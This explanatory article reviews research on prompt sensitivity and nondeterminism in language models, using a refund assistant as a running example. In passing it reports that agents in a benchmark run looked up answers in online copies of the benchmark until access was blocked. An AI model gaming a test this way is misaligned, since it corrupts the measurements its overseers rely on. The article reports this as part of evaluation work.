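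Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to templates is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their human marking supports this for average scores but not for single cases. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong on 73 per cent of the questions and mixed on the other 27 per cent. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the answers were mixed on 7 of the 50 questions, although its accuracy on the full benchmark barely differed between templates. The gains and losses must have cancelled out, as they did in the ten-claim example.

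Part of the objection doesn't apply to Brittlebench, because Romanou and colleagues asked for a letter and marked the answer the model actually wrote, rather than using option probabilities. A correct reply in an unexpected form could still count as wrong, which might explain some of the heavy losses that padding caused in small models. This is less likely to explain the losses from typos, since misspelling a question is unlikely to change the form of the answer. The two studies mostly agree that paraphrasing hardly changes average accuracy.

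The two studies also altered different parts of the prompt. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions, which a template would keep constant. The typos and paraphrased questions in Brittlebench are closer to what a customer might type into a slot. If the refund shop uses a fixed template, it removes the kind of variation Hua and colleagues studied, though that variation may never have been serious. Customers can still make typos in the form's written reason, and typos are among the changes that lowered every model's score in Brittlebench by at least six points in the worst case.

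### Rewordings that change the question

Experiments on wording also depend on the rewording keeping the original meaning. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite three benchmarks in two ways, by replacing words with synonyms and by rearranging sentences, for example from active to passive. They then tested 23 models at temperature zero. On MMLU, scores fell by an average of 7.7 points with synonyms and 1.6 points with rearranged sentences.

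Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores far more than paraphrasing did for most models in Brittlebench, and an example from Kostić and colleagues suggests why. The original question is about an idea of the psychologist Abraham Maslow, and the correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory. In the rewritten version, the correct answer is "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate. If the rewriting made some questions harder for everyone, we would expect scores to fall but rankings to stay the same. On MMLU, the rankings were almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.98. Larger models' scores also fell more than those of small models, perhaps because the larger models had learned more of the original terms.

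SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage, gives a cleaner figure because Kostić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change that phrase. Synonyms lowered scores, which measured word overlap with the correct answer, by 3.4 points, and rearranged sentences lowered them by 2.7. Larger models tended to lose less on this test. Rankings were less stable than on MMLU, with correlations of 0.93 for synonyms and 0.87 for rearranged sentences.

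### What happens inside the model

Why should a typo matter more than a paraphrase? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for an answer in the hidden states of 11 small models with up to 4 billion parameters. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the prompt at a given layer of the model. Let Δh be the difference between the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, and let g be the gradient, which describes how strongly the log probability of the next token responds to small changes in the hidden state. To a first approximation, the two prompts' log probabilities for the correct answer then satisfy

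|difference in log probability| ≤ size of g × size of Δh

If a model brought equivalent prompts together as it processed them, Δh would shrink and the two answers would have to converge. Image classifiers do something like this. In one that Liu and Chu trained, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the layers. In the language models, equivalent prompts moved apart. For Llama 3.2 3B on science questions, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank through the layers, but not enough to stop the limit from rising.

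Even when the limit is high, the answers may be similar. The approximation is also less reliable in the late layers, where the two hidden states are no longer close. Liu and Chu therefore intervened directly by making the two prompts' hidden states equal at a chosen layer, which reduced sensitivity. The result supports their account, although one would expect matching hidden states to produce more similar outputs anyway.

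The distances do fit the pattern in Brittlebench. In a comparison on Qwen1.5 4B, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, since a misspelling breaks a word into different tokens while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact.

They also report that in 9 of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the correct answer's raw score than the question did. A template that asks for a single letter could raise the raw scores of A, B, C and D together without changing which one is highest, so this result need not mean that templates decide the answers.

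### Steady averages, changing cases

Messing reports much lower figures for the effect of wording. The first come from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Messing collected 141 usable responses to 36 of its prompts from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Three other models then rated each response as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the judging instructions.

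The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the squared error in the average safety rating, and disagreement between judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7 per cent. Instruction wording that made the whole panel stricter or more lenient accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. A further 12.4 per cent arose because the same wording affected different judges differently, which a team with a single judge could not average out. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost.

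Messing varied the instructions to the judges but not the hazardous requests, so the low figure doesn't show whether a model that refuses a hazardous request in one phrasing would comply with it in another.

The MMLU analysis needs no judge, because the benchmark has an answer key. Messing put 200 questions to three models in four wordings. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across the wordings. The terms involving wording together made up 2.7 per cent of the squared error, while differences between questions made up about 80 per cent.

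Brittlebench attributes more than half of the variance on the same benchmark to wording. Much of the gap arises because Romanou and colleagues count how often single answers change between right and wrong, while Messing measures the uncertainty of an average, in which such changes largely cancel. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time, so that its total variance is 0.16, half from case difficulty and half from template-case interaction. In a test of 200 questions, each asked in four wordings, case difficulty adds 0.08/200, or 0.0004, to the squared standard error, and the interaction adds 0.08/800, or 0.0001. Wording then causes half of the variation in single answers but a fifth of the squared standard error of the average.

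The rest of the gap probably comes mainly from different kinds of rewording. Messing accepted a new wording only if it kept the task, the inserted question, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method the same, whereas Romanou and colleagues deliberately damaged the text with typos and padding.

Larger changes to the developer's own text can matter more. AI agents run inside a harness, software that supplies the system prompt and tools and decides when to call the model again. Messing treated harnesses as different wordings and reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Different models did better in different harnesses, and this variation had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once Messing included the variation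 between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Messing's MMLU result is somewhat reassuring for a manager at the refund shop who wants to predict next month's error rate, provided the developers make only careful changes to the template. But a stable average doesn't help a customer whose claim fails under the new template and would have passed under the old one.

### Why choosing the best template isn't enough

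A developer can avoid the problem by testing many templates and keeping the best, to the extent that some templates are better than others on every case. Sadrieh measured how often that is so in four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, each with 5 to 15 human-written templates.

The measure compares two gaps. The global gap is the difference in average score between the best and the worst template. The local gap is the difference between the best and the worst score on a single case, averaged over all cases. The interaction fraction is

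1 − (global gap / local gap)

In the ten-claim example, every wording scores 70 per cent, so the global gap is 0. Every claim succeeds under some wordings and fails under others, so the local gap is 1, and the interaction fraction is 100 per cent. If one wording failed on every claim and the other nine never failed, both gaps would be 1 and the interaction fraction would be 0.

Sadrieh's average was 54 per cent. The fraction averaged above 70 per cent on ANLI, a deliberately difficult set that asks whether one statement follows from another, and on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. It was only 15 per cent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, because a few templates did badly on nearly every case. The fraction was lower for the larger models, falling from 57 to 53 per cent in the Llama family and from 66 to 41 per cent in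 the Qwen family.

The 54 per cent is a ratio of gaps, not a share of variance. A case that fails under one template out of 15 widens the local gap as much as one that fails under seven, so rare failures have a large effect on the ratio. Sadrieh also scored answers by their word overlap with a reference text, which can introduce the marking errors that Hua and colleagues describe. The figure is best read as evidence that interaction is common in small models, and it may be lower in the much larger models that companies deploy.

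When a template's effect depends mostly on the case, choosing a different template only changes which cases fail. In the ten-claim example, no wording gets every claim right. But searching among templates would help on a task like HellaSwag, because it would at least eliminate the ones that fail everywhere.

A search can also inflate the winning template's score. Messing calculates the expected inflation by multiplying the standard deviation of the noise in the scores by the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. If ten templates are equally accurate and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the top score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. The shop can avoid this inflation by testing the chosen template again on fresh claims.

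Combining templates can succeed where choosing one fails. Each of the ten claims comes out right under seven wordings, so a majority vote over all ten wordings decides every claim correctly. Repeating wording 1 ten times and taking a vote would still get three claims wrong. But voting over wordings requires ten calls to the model for each claim, and it fails on any claim that most wordings get wrong, even though a single wording might get it right.

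### Safety filters and alignment tests

Companies also use prompted models as filters that block harmful content. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) examined seven open-weight models that accept images and text. Each prompt told the model to begin its reply with U for unsafe or S for safe. The filter's score is the probability of U relative to S, and a company would block anything that scores above a chosen cut-off.

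Weng and colleagues ran 15 versions of the prompt on two benchmarks. The standard deviation of an input's score across the versions averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. Suppose an image's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the cut-off is 0.5, the image would score below it and get through with about three in ten wordings. On both benchmarks, every model more often misclassified the inputs whose scores varied most. For a typical prompt, the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 18 to 34 percentage points.

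These scores come from the probabilities of the first token, and Weng and colleagues cite earlier work in which written answers were more stable than such probabilities. The instability may therefore be smaller in a filter that reads the model's full reply. But if a filter uses the first-token score to decide what to block, the instability can affect those decisions as well as the evaluation results.

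Averaging the scores from all 15 prompts gave better probabilities than the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaging three prompts gave 60 per cent of the typical gain over one. A single prompt did better still when Weng and colleagues used labelled examples to choose it and correct its scores, but only on new inputs from the same benchmark as those examples. On the other benchmark, the average of 15 prompts, corrected in the same way, was better for six of the seven models. Weng and colleagues had set the cut-offs to flag 5 per cent of safe inputs, but on this other benchmark the corrected single prompt flagged 19.5 per cent and the corrected average 17.4 per cent.

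Text filters can be just as sensitive. Weng and colleagues cite Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark (2026), in which paraphrasing the moderation policy changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points.

There is less evidence on alignment tests, which measure tendencies such as dishonesty or flattery. Small experiments have produced noisy results, and the effects of rewording vary across models and tests. To separate these effects from chance, testers have to run the original prompt many times and check whether rewording changes the score more than repetition does. They also need many scenarios, because an effect that appears in two or three may be specific to them.

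## What still varies when every user sends the same template

Suppose the refund shop sends every claim to the model through one template. The decision can still vary for five reasons. The software picks tokens at random, and the provider's servers may round their arithmetic differently from one moment to the next. Customers fill the template's slots with different content, the shop's systems add documents and records, and the provider can replace the model.

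### Sampling

Sampling turns the model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. If the scores of two tokens differ by d and the temperature is T, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring token are e^(d/T):1. In the earlier example, "approve" has probability 0.7 and "decline" 0.3. If those are the probabilities at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises the odds in favour of "approve" from 7:3 to about 69:1, so the chance of "decline" falls from 30 per cent to 1.4 per cent. But if "approve" starts at 0.51, the same change raises its probability only to 0.55, and customers with identical claims will still often get different decisions.

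At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which removes sampling variance but can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose the model gives the correct decision a probability of 0.8 on 60 claims and 0.4 on another 40. With sampling at temperature 1, it gets 64 right on average (48 + 16). At temperature zero it gets the same 60 right and the same 40 wrong every time, so the errors always fall on the same customers, as they do with a fixed template. The run-to-run part of the variance falls from 0.19 to 0, while the case-difficulty part rises from 0.04 to 0.24.

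Developers can instead fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. This makes a decision easier to reproduce, but it doesn't change the probabilities the model assigns to each option, so another seed might have produced the opposite decision. Rabanser and colleagues note that users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

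### Chance compared with wording

Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), measured the effects of chance and wording separately. They had eight open-weight models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, sort 4,000 short news texts into four categories. Each reply had to contain a JSON object with exactly three fields: the category, a quotation of five to ten words from the text, and a list of three short phrases copied from it. They wrote the prompt in four wordings and ran each three times at temperature 0.2.

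For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of replies that met all these requirements. The last column shows how often a text had the same result, valid or invalid, in all three runs of the original prompt.

| Model | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Same result in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3 | 0.7 | 58.0 | 8.1 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.0 | 8.8 | 15.2 | 44.7 | 80.5 |
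| Mistral 7B | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 40.8 | 87.1 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 40.5 | 40.2 | 44.9 | 46.5 | 87.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 11.7 | 7.8 | 15.9 | 0.8 | 94.5 |

For Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, rewording the prompt did far more damage than chance, mostly to the format of the replies. With each rewording, Qwen2.5 gave the same category as it did under the original prompt about 95 per cent of the time, even where almost none of its replies met the format requirements. A shop whose software has to read the replies would lose many correct decisions because of their format.

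However, the rewordings were not quite equivalent. The original prompt and rewording 2 call the three phrases a "list". Rewordings 1 and 3, on which Qwen2.5 collapsed, leave that word out. In the failed reply that Maiti and Chowdhury print, the model wrote the phrases one after another without the brackets that mark a list in JSON. The missing word can't explain Llama 3's results, because that model did badly on rewording 2 and well on rewording 3. But a developer editing a template could easily drop such a word without noticing.

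### Repeated questions about cancer treatment

Medical studies have found very different levels of repeatability. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies of models that recommend cancer treatment, which hospitals usually decide in a meeting of specialists. Only nine of the studies tested the same question more than once. In one, with 362 breast cancer patients, 32 per cent of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across repeated identical queries. In another, on head and neck cancer, the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 100 per cent.

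These models are old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and the ChatGPT versions in the review run from 3.5 to o1. The two figures also come from different cancers and research teams, so they don't show that one model was three times as stable as the other. A model is also less likely to be "fully consistent" the more times a prompt is repeated. If each answer has a 90 per cent chance of giving the model's usual recommendation, three answers will all give it 73 per cent of the time, and ten answers will all give it 35 per cent of the time. Readers can't easily tell how much of the inconsistency came from sampling, because only three of the 31 studies fully reported settings such as temperature.

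### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 both times, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101.

Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would change between two identical requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises the explanation that He and colleagues at Thinking Machines gave in 2025. The individual routines that run on the chips can return exactly the same result whenever their inputs have the same shape. What changes is the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together:

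1. The server combines a customer's request with whatever other requests it is handling.
2. The size of the batch affects how the routines divide up their additions.
3. A different order of additions changes the last digits of the token scores.
4. If the top two scores are almost equal, they can swap places, and the software picks a different token.
5. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer can change as well.

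A refund decision could therefore depend on how many strangers were using the same service at that moment.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which batching changed a model's output even at temperature zero. The experiment ran one prompt on Qwen3 8B, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the output first differed from the original at the 58th token. The output did not change in batches of 32 or 128 identical prompts, or in a batch of 128 different prompts. Because the experiment used only one prompt, it can't establish how often batching changes an output.

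*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) likewise reports that results differ across runs at temperature zero and that fixing the seed is not always enough. The seed controls only the random draws, and there are none at temperature zero. Batch-invariant serving fixes batch effects by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A team that runs its own model can set this up, but a team that rents one has to rely on its provider.

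*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists benchmark tests, model judges and regression suites among the practices that still rely on the false assumption that temperature-zero output is reproducible. Its approach is to fine-tune models to reduce the token flips that batching causes.

### Near-ties behind a steady answer

Even if the provider offers perfectly deterministic serving, the assistant approves the claim every time whether "approve" has probability 0.501 and "decline" 0.499, or "approve" has probability 0.99. Someone repeating the request couldn't distinguish the two cases, though the scores differ by 0.004 in the first and by about 4.6 in the second. An extra space in the customer's text or a reordered policy passage could easily reverse the first decision. One might expect a near-tie in the kettle claim, where the damage is obvious but the purchase date is one day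 over the limit.

The shop could look for near-ties by reading the token probabilities, if its provider supplies them, or by running the claim repeatedly at a higher temperature. With a model that reasons before answering, the probability of the final word can be misleading. After three paragraphs in favour of approval, the model may give "approve" a probability close to 1, even if a near-tie in the first sentence led it to argue for approval. For such a model, rerunning the whole answer from the start is a better test.

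Asking the model how confident it is works less well. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after each task, and on the customer-service tasks, most models' ratings distinguished failures from successes no better than chance.

### Fifteen models, tested repeatedly

That study tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, is the airline simulation, where an agent succeeds only if it leaves the airline's database in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

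They repeated each task and scored outcome consistency with the (2p − 1)² formula, on which 1 is perfect consistency. For prompt robustness, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of hurried users, with abbreviations, sentence fragments and minor typos. The score is

accuracy on the reworded tasks / accuracy on the original tasks

with a maximum of 1. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models ran at their default settings, so those models' inconsistency includes sampling. Web pages and the simulated customers' replies could also differ between runs.

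In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, outcome consistency averaged over the two benchmarks ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and prompt robustness ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The preprint mistakenly gave a task no credit for consistency unless all its runs agreed, an error the tracker corrects. The table shows five of the models, with figures from Princeton's *Provider* and *Benchmark* pages and its pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

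| Model and release | Customer service: accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | GAIA: accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 |
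| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 |

On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku was as consistent as Gemini 3.5 Flash because it failed most questions every time. GPT-5.5 was much more capable than Haiku but far less consistent. On at least four in ten GAIA tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs diverge more. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

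Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs of each customer-service task, but the published accuracies fit three (79.5 per cent is 62 out of 78, and no whole number out of 130 gives that figure). If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 got the same result every time on 21 of the 26 tasks and mixed results on 5. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3 per cent and a prompt robustness of 0.87 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2, whose consistency score implies mixed results on 6 tasks. GPT-5.5 thus solved many more tasks, and rewording no longer lowered its average accuracy, but repeating a task changed the result almost as often as before. A shop that adopted GPT-5.5 and standardised its customers' wording would remove a source of variation that was already small on average.

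A model can have a prompt robustness of 1.00 even when its accuracy changes, because gains and losses can cancel out and the formula doesn't count overall improvement. Claude 3 Haiku also scored 1.00 on customer service, where its accuracy was already too low to fall much.

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that reliability has improved less than accuracy. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's confidence ratings. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on GAIA rose by almost 24 percentage points, while overall reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.82. On customer service tasks, accuracy rose by about 10 points and reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.86. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer models because the reliability score includes abilities, such as recovering from failed tool calls, on which most models were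 already close to the maximum. This ceiling explains less about the consistency scores, most of which are still well below the maximum.

### What customers put in the slots

A single template can work well with one text and fail with the next. Maiti and Chowdhury's figures can be used to estimate how much of this variation is chance. If a text produces a valid reply with probability p, three runs all agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, which equals 1 − 3p(1 − p). For Qwen2.5 they agreed on 91.4 per cent of texts, so p(1 − p), the variance due to chance, averaged about 0.029. With 50.3 per cent of replies valid, the total variance was 0.25. Chance therefore accounted for about 11 per cent of the variance, and differences between texts for the other 89 per cent. By the same calculation, the share due to the texts ranged from 74 to 89 per cent across all eight models.

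So a tester who ran one news text through these models a hundred times would have missed most of the variation that users of the template would see. The share missed might be quite different for another task or at a higher temperature.

Variation between slots is sometimes appropriate. A customer with a cracked kettle and a customer who has changed their mind should often get different decisions. The shop wants to avoid making different decisions based on two descriptions of the same cracked kettle. To measure that, it needs several people to describe one case in their own words.

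The effect of such differences may depend on what the assistant is allowed to do. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does less harm in customer service because the agent has only a few valid courses of action, whereas on GAIA a slight misreading can lead to a completely different web search. The refund template, with its three permitted answers, would be closer to the customer-service tasks. But their explanation doesn't fit the two Gemini Pro models in the table, which lost slightly more accuracy from rewording on customer service than on GAIA.

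Replacing free text with fixed fields removes differences in wording and can ensure that people supply the necessary facts. In their review, Konzmann and colleagues found that studies using unstructured case descriptions often reported lower accuracy, because the models did not detect that critical information was missing, such as whether a breast cancer patient had reached menopause. But fixed fields can also leave out facts that matter. One study in the review traced disagreements with the specialists to facts the structured prompt left out, such as a patient's frailty. If the refund form has no place for "the courier delivered it a week late", two customers who deserve different decisions will send the model the same input. The assistant will look consistent if it gives both customers the same decision, even though that decision will be wrong for one of them.

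### Documents, records and history

The software around the model also fills slots in the template, with material that customers never see. To test one kind of change in this material, Rabanser and colleagues renamed the fields in database results, rearranged the results' structure and rewrote times such as 14:00 as 2:00 PM, all without changing the meaning. Averaged over the two benchmarks, 11 of the 15 models kept at least 94% of their original accuracy, and the worst kept 82%.

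These tests left out larger changes, such as a reorganised database or a document with a new layout. They also didn't change the facts themselves, which can matter even when the prompt stays the same. In the tumour-board review, a chatbot built on Claude 2, a 2023 model, was 89 per cent accurate with treatment guidelines in its context, compared with 86 per cent for Claude 2 alone.

In the chat version of the refund assistant, two customers can open with the same words and still end up with different conversation histories. If sampling produces a request for a photograph in one chat and for a receipt in the other, the model's input differs from then on. A form that calls the model once per claim avoids this, unless the shop also inserts notes from earlier contacts.

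The shop can freeze some of this material by recording which version of the returns policy each claim used and by always inserting the passages in the same sequence. It shouldn't freeze the order records, because a correct decision depends on up-to-date facts, but it can save the complete context of each claim. Without that context, staff investigating a complaint may rerun the template with today's documents and get a different answer from the one the customer received.

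### A new model behind the same template

A provider can change the model while the shop's template stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues warn that each update can alter reliability in ways that accuracy scores don't capture, and they recommend automatic regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of cases after every change. They did not measure the effect of unannounced updates, but their scores for successive models show how large the effect of an announced update can be. A shop that moved from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably like the higher average, but some customers might lose decisions they would have won with the older model.

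Suppose a new model raises accuracy on 1,000 test claims from 90 to 92 per cent. It may have corrected 20 errors and introduced none, or corrected 60 and introduced 40. The totals are the same either way, so the shop has to compare the decisions claim by claim. It also needs to know how often the old model's decisions change between runs. If two runs differ on 3 per cent of claims, about 30 of the 100 changed results in the second case might have occurred without any update.

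The software that connects the model to its tools can also change results. The Princeton team found that their GAIA agent had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing. They also found agents looking up answers in online copies of the benchmark, and blocked access to the common ones. The team published these repairs with the new scores, so readers know that earlier and later results are not directly comparable, but a commercial service may not tell its customers about such changes.

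If a provider offers dated versions of a model, the shop can keep using one until the provider withdraws it. The model then stays the same, but the surrounding software and the way the provider groups requests on its servers can still change.

### Finding the variation in the refund form

All five kinds of variation can occur with the refund form, which has an order number and a short written reason. The shop can find them by starting with the saved context of real claims, such as the kettle claim, and changing one thing at a time.

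| What the shop changes | What it keeps the same | What new disagreement would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it sends the saved context 20 times | Everything within its control | Sampling and numerical differences |
| The written reason, in ten people's words | The facts of the claim, order record and policy passages | Sensitivity to what customers write |
| The retrieved passages and records, by running the searches again | The customer's entries | Changes in the shop's own documents and data |
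| The model version | The saved context | Effects of an update |

If the service offers a temperature setting, the shop can repeat the first test at zero. Any remaining difference between runs must come from the provider's servers or software. Every later test needs several runs per input. Otherwise, the shop might blame a customer's wording or a new model for a difference caused by chance.

Different results call for different fixes. If 20 runs of the kettle claim with an unchanged context split 14 to 6, rewriting the form's instructions for customers won't make the decision consistent, and the shop might do better to send such claims to staff. If the decision stays the same over 20 runs but changes when someone writes "cracked on arrival" instead of "lid broken", the written reason is the problem. Replacing it with six buttons would make the second test unnecessary, but the shop would still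 have to run the other three.

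## Ways of restricting inputs, and whether the restriction holds

Six buttons are only one way to keep customers' wording away from the model. The shop could also ask for details in separate fields, have another model convert free text into a standard form, or reject messages unrelated to refunds.

| Device | What the customer sends | What reaches the model that decides | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
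| Closed menu | A choice from a list | The template with a listed value in its slot | Order records, policy passages, an "other" box |
| Form | Several short fields | The template with the customer's own words in its slots | Any field that accepts text |
| Rewriting | Free text | A standard version that another model produced | Mistakes by the rewriting model |
| Off-topic filter | Free text | Every message that passes, unchanged | Off-topic requests in disguise |

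### Closed menus

A closed menu is the best case for constraint because testers can try every input the model will ever receive. This is possible only if the model's whole context, including the button choice, comes from a finite list. Suppose the shop's software replaces the raw order record with three coded fields: time since purchase (up to 30 days, 31 to 60 days, or longer), one of five product types, and whether the customer has opened the box. It always inserts the same policy text. With six reasons on the menu, there are 6 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 180 possible inputs, and staff can work out the correct decision for each.

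If the model is frozen and its output is deterministic, the shop can learn every decision the assistant will make by running each input once. It could then save the 180 answers in a table and stop calling the model.

If decisions vary between runs, the shop has to repeat each input. When an input produces no errors in n independent runs, its error rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With 200 runs the limit is 1.5 per cent. To make the claim for all 180 inputs at once, the shop can replace 0.05 with 0.05/180, which raises the limit to 4 per cent. Getting every input below 1 per cent would take about 815 error-free runs of each, or 147,000 in total, which is a lot of testing for a refund desk but possible.

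The result holds for any mix of claims. The overall error rate is the average of the inputs' error rates, weighted by how often customers send each input, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If every input has an error rate below 1 per cent, the overall rate will stay below 1 per cent even if a faulty batch of kettles completely changes the mix. Testing a random sample of last month's claims can't guarantee this.

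All this depends on the list staying finite. Including a raw order record, with its prices, dates and product names, makes exhaustive testing impractical, and follow-up questions can too. Six buttons at each of five steps give 7,776 sequences, which the shop could still test. But if the model's replies stay in the context and differ between runs, there are far more contexts than sequences.

The guarantee also covers only the claim as the software has coded it. With three time bands, the assistant can't treat a kettle that is one day late differently from one that is 30 days late. Someone whose reason is missing from the menu has to press the nearest button, phone the shop or give up. If the shop adds an "other" button with a text box, the most unusual claims will arrive as free text. Customers may also learn that "arrived damaged" works and press it for a kettle they dropped. The assistant's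 response to that button would remain perfectly predictable, but the shop would pay more refunds it didn't owe.

### Forms and structured prompts

A form lets users give more detail, but its possible inputs can't all be tested. Supporters of forms hope that breaking a request into parts will still make the answers more consistent, and there is some evidence for this from prompts that a program restructured.

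In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions and had a model reword each one in ten ways, some with typos, vague phrasing or irrelevant background. A second model answered all 132,000 prompts and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. The instructions that scored well in every version tended to contain specialist terms and explicit directions, such as a request to "compare and contrast". Xie and colleagues then built a program that adds both features to a prompt, and tested it on 2,000 samples for each of six kinds of task.

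| Task | Average score before | After | Standard deviation before | After | Change in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 | −40% |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 | −33% |
| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 | −23% |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 | −29% |
| Health | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 | −50% |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 | −53% |

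On a second measure, word overlap, the spread fell by 41 per cent for code and 50 per cent for health. (Xie and colleagues call this a reduction in variance, but the figures are standard deviations. The variance of the code scores fell by about 64 per cent.)

In health and creative writing, the answers' scores varied less but were slightly lower on average. Xie and colleagues consider this worthwhile because the weakest answers improve. They seem to be right for health, where the score of an answer one standard deviation below average rose from about 74.8 to 77.1. In creative writing, the score of such an answer fell from about 69.7 to 68.3, so only the very weakest answers improved.

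In one of their examples, the original prompt asks for a Python function that sorts a list, and the improved prompt names QuickSort, a particular sorting method. This suggests that the answers vary less partly because the program has made a choice that the user left open. A user who wanted the simplest possible code will now consistently get QuickSort instead.

Xie and colleagues also report a "scaling law" in which instructions with higher average scores had less spread. Across the 12,000 instructions, a straight line explained 70 per cent of the variation. Some of this follows from the scoring scale. An instruction that averages 95 out of 100 has little room to vary, and one very bad answer both lowers the average and widens the spread.

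Structure can also help by collecting facts that people forget to give. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short prompts such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" with versions that added a role or rules, some context and an answer format. Over four tasks and three commercial models, answers to the short prompts averaged 5.67 out of 8, and answers to the longer ones averaged 7.50. Letting the model ask up to three questions first gave 6.67 and took almost twice as many turns. The experiment was small, and the people who ran the prompts also scored the answers. They also knew what to put in the extra parts, while a customer facing an empty field may not know.

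In *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2025) tested a form on 58 students in a graduate robotics course. For two lab sessions, 26 of them had to use the form to reach the model. They chose whether they wanted to understand, implement or debug something, then filled in fields that the software combined into a prompt. The other 32 used ChatGPT freely, and in the third session everyone did.

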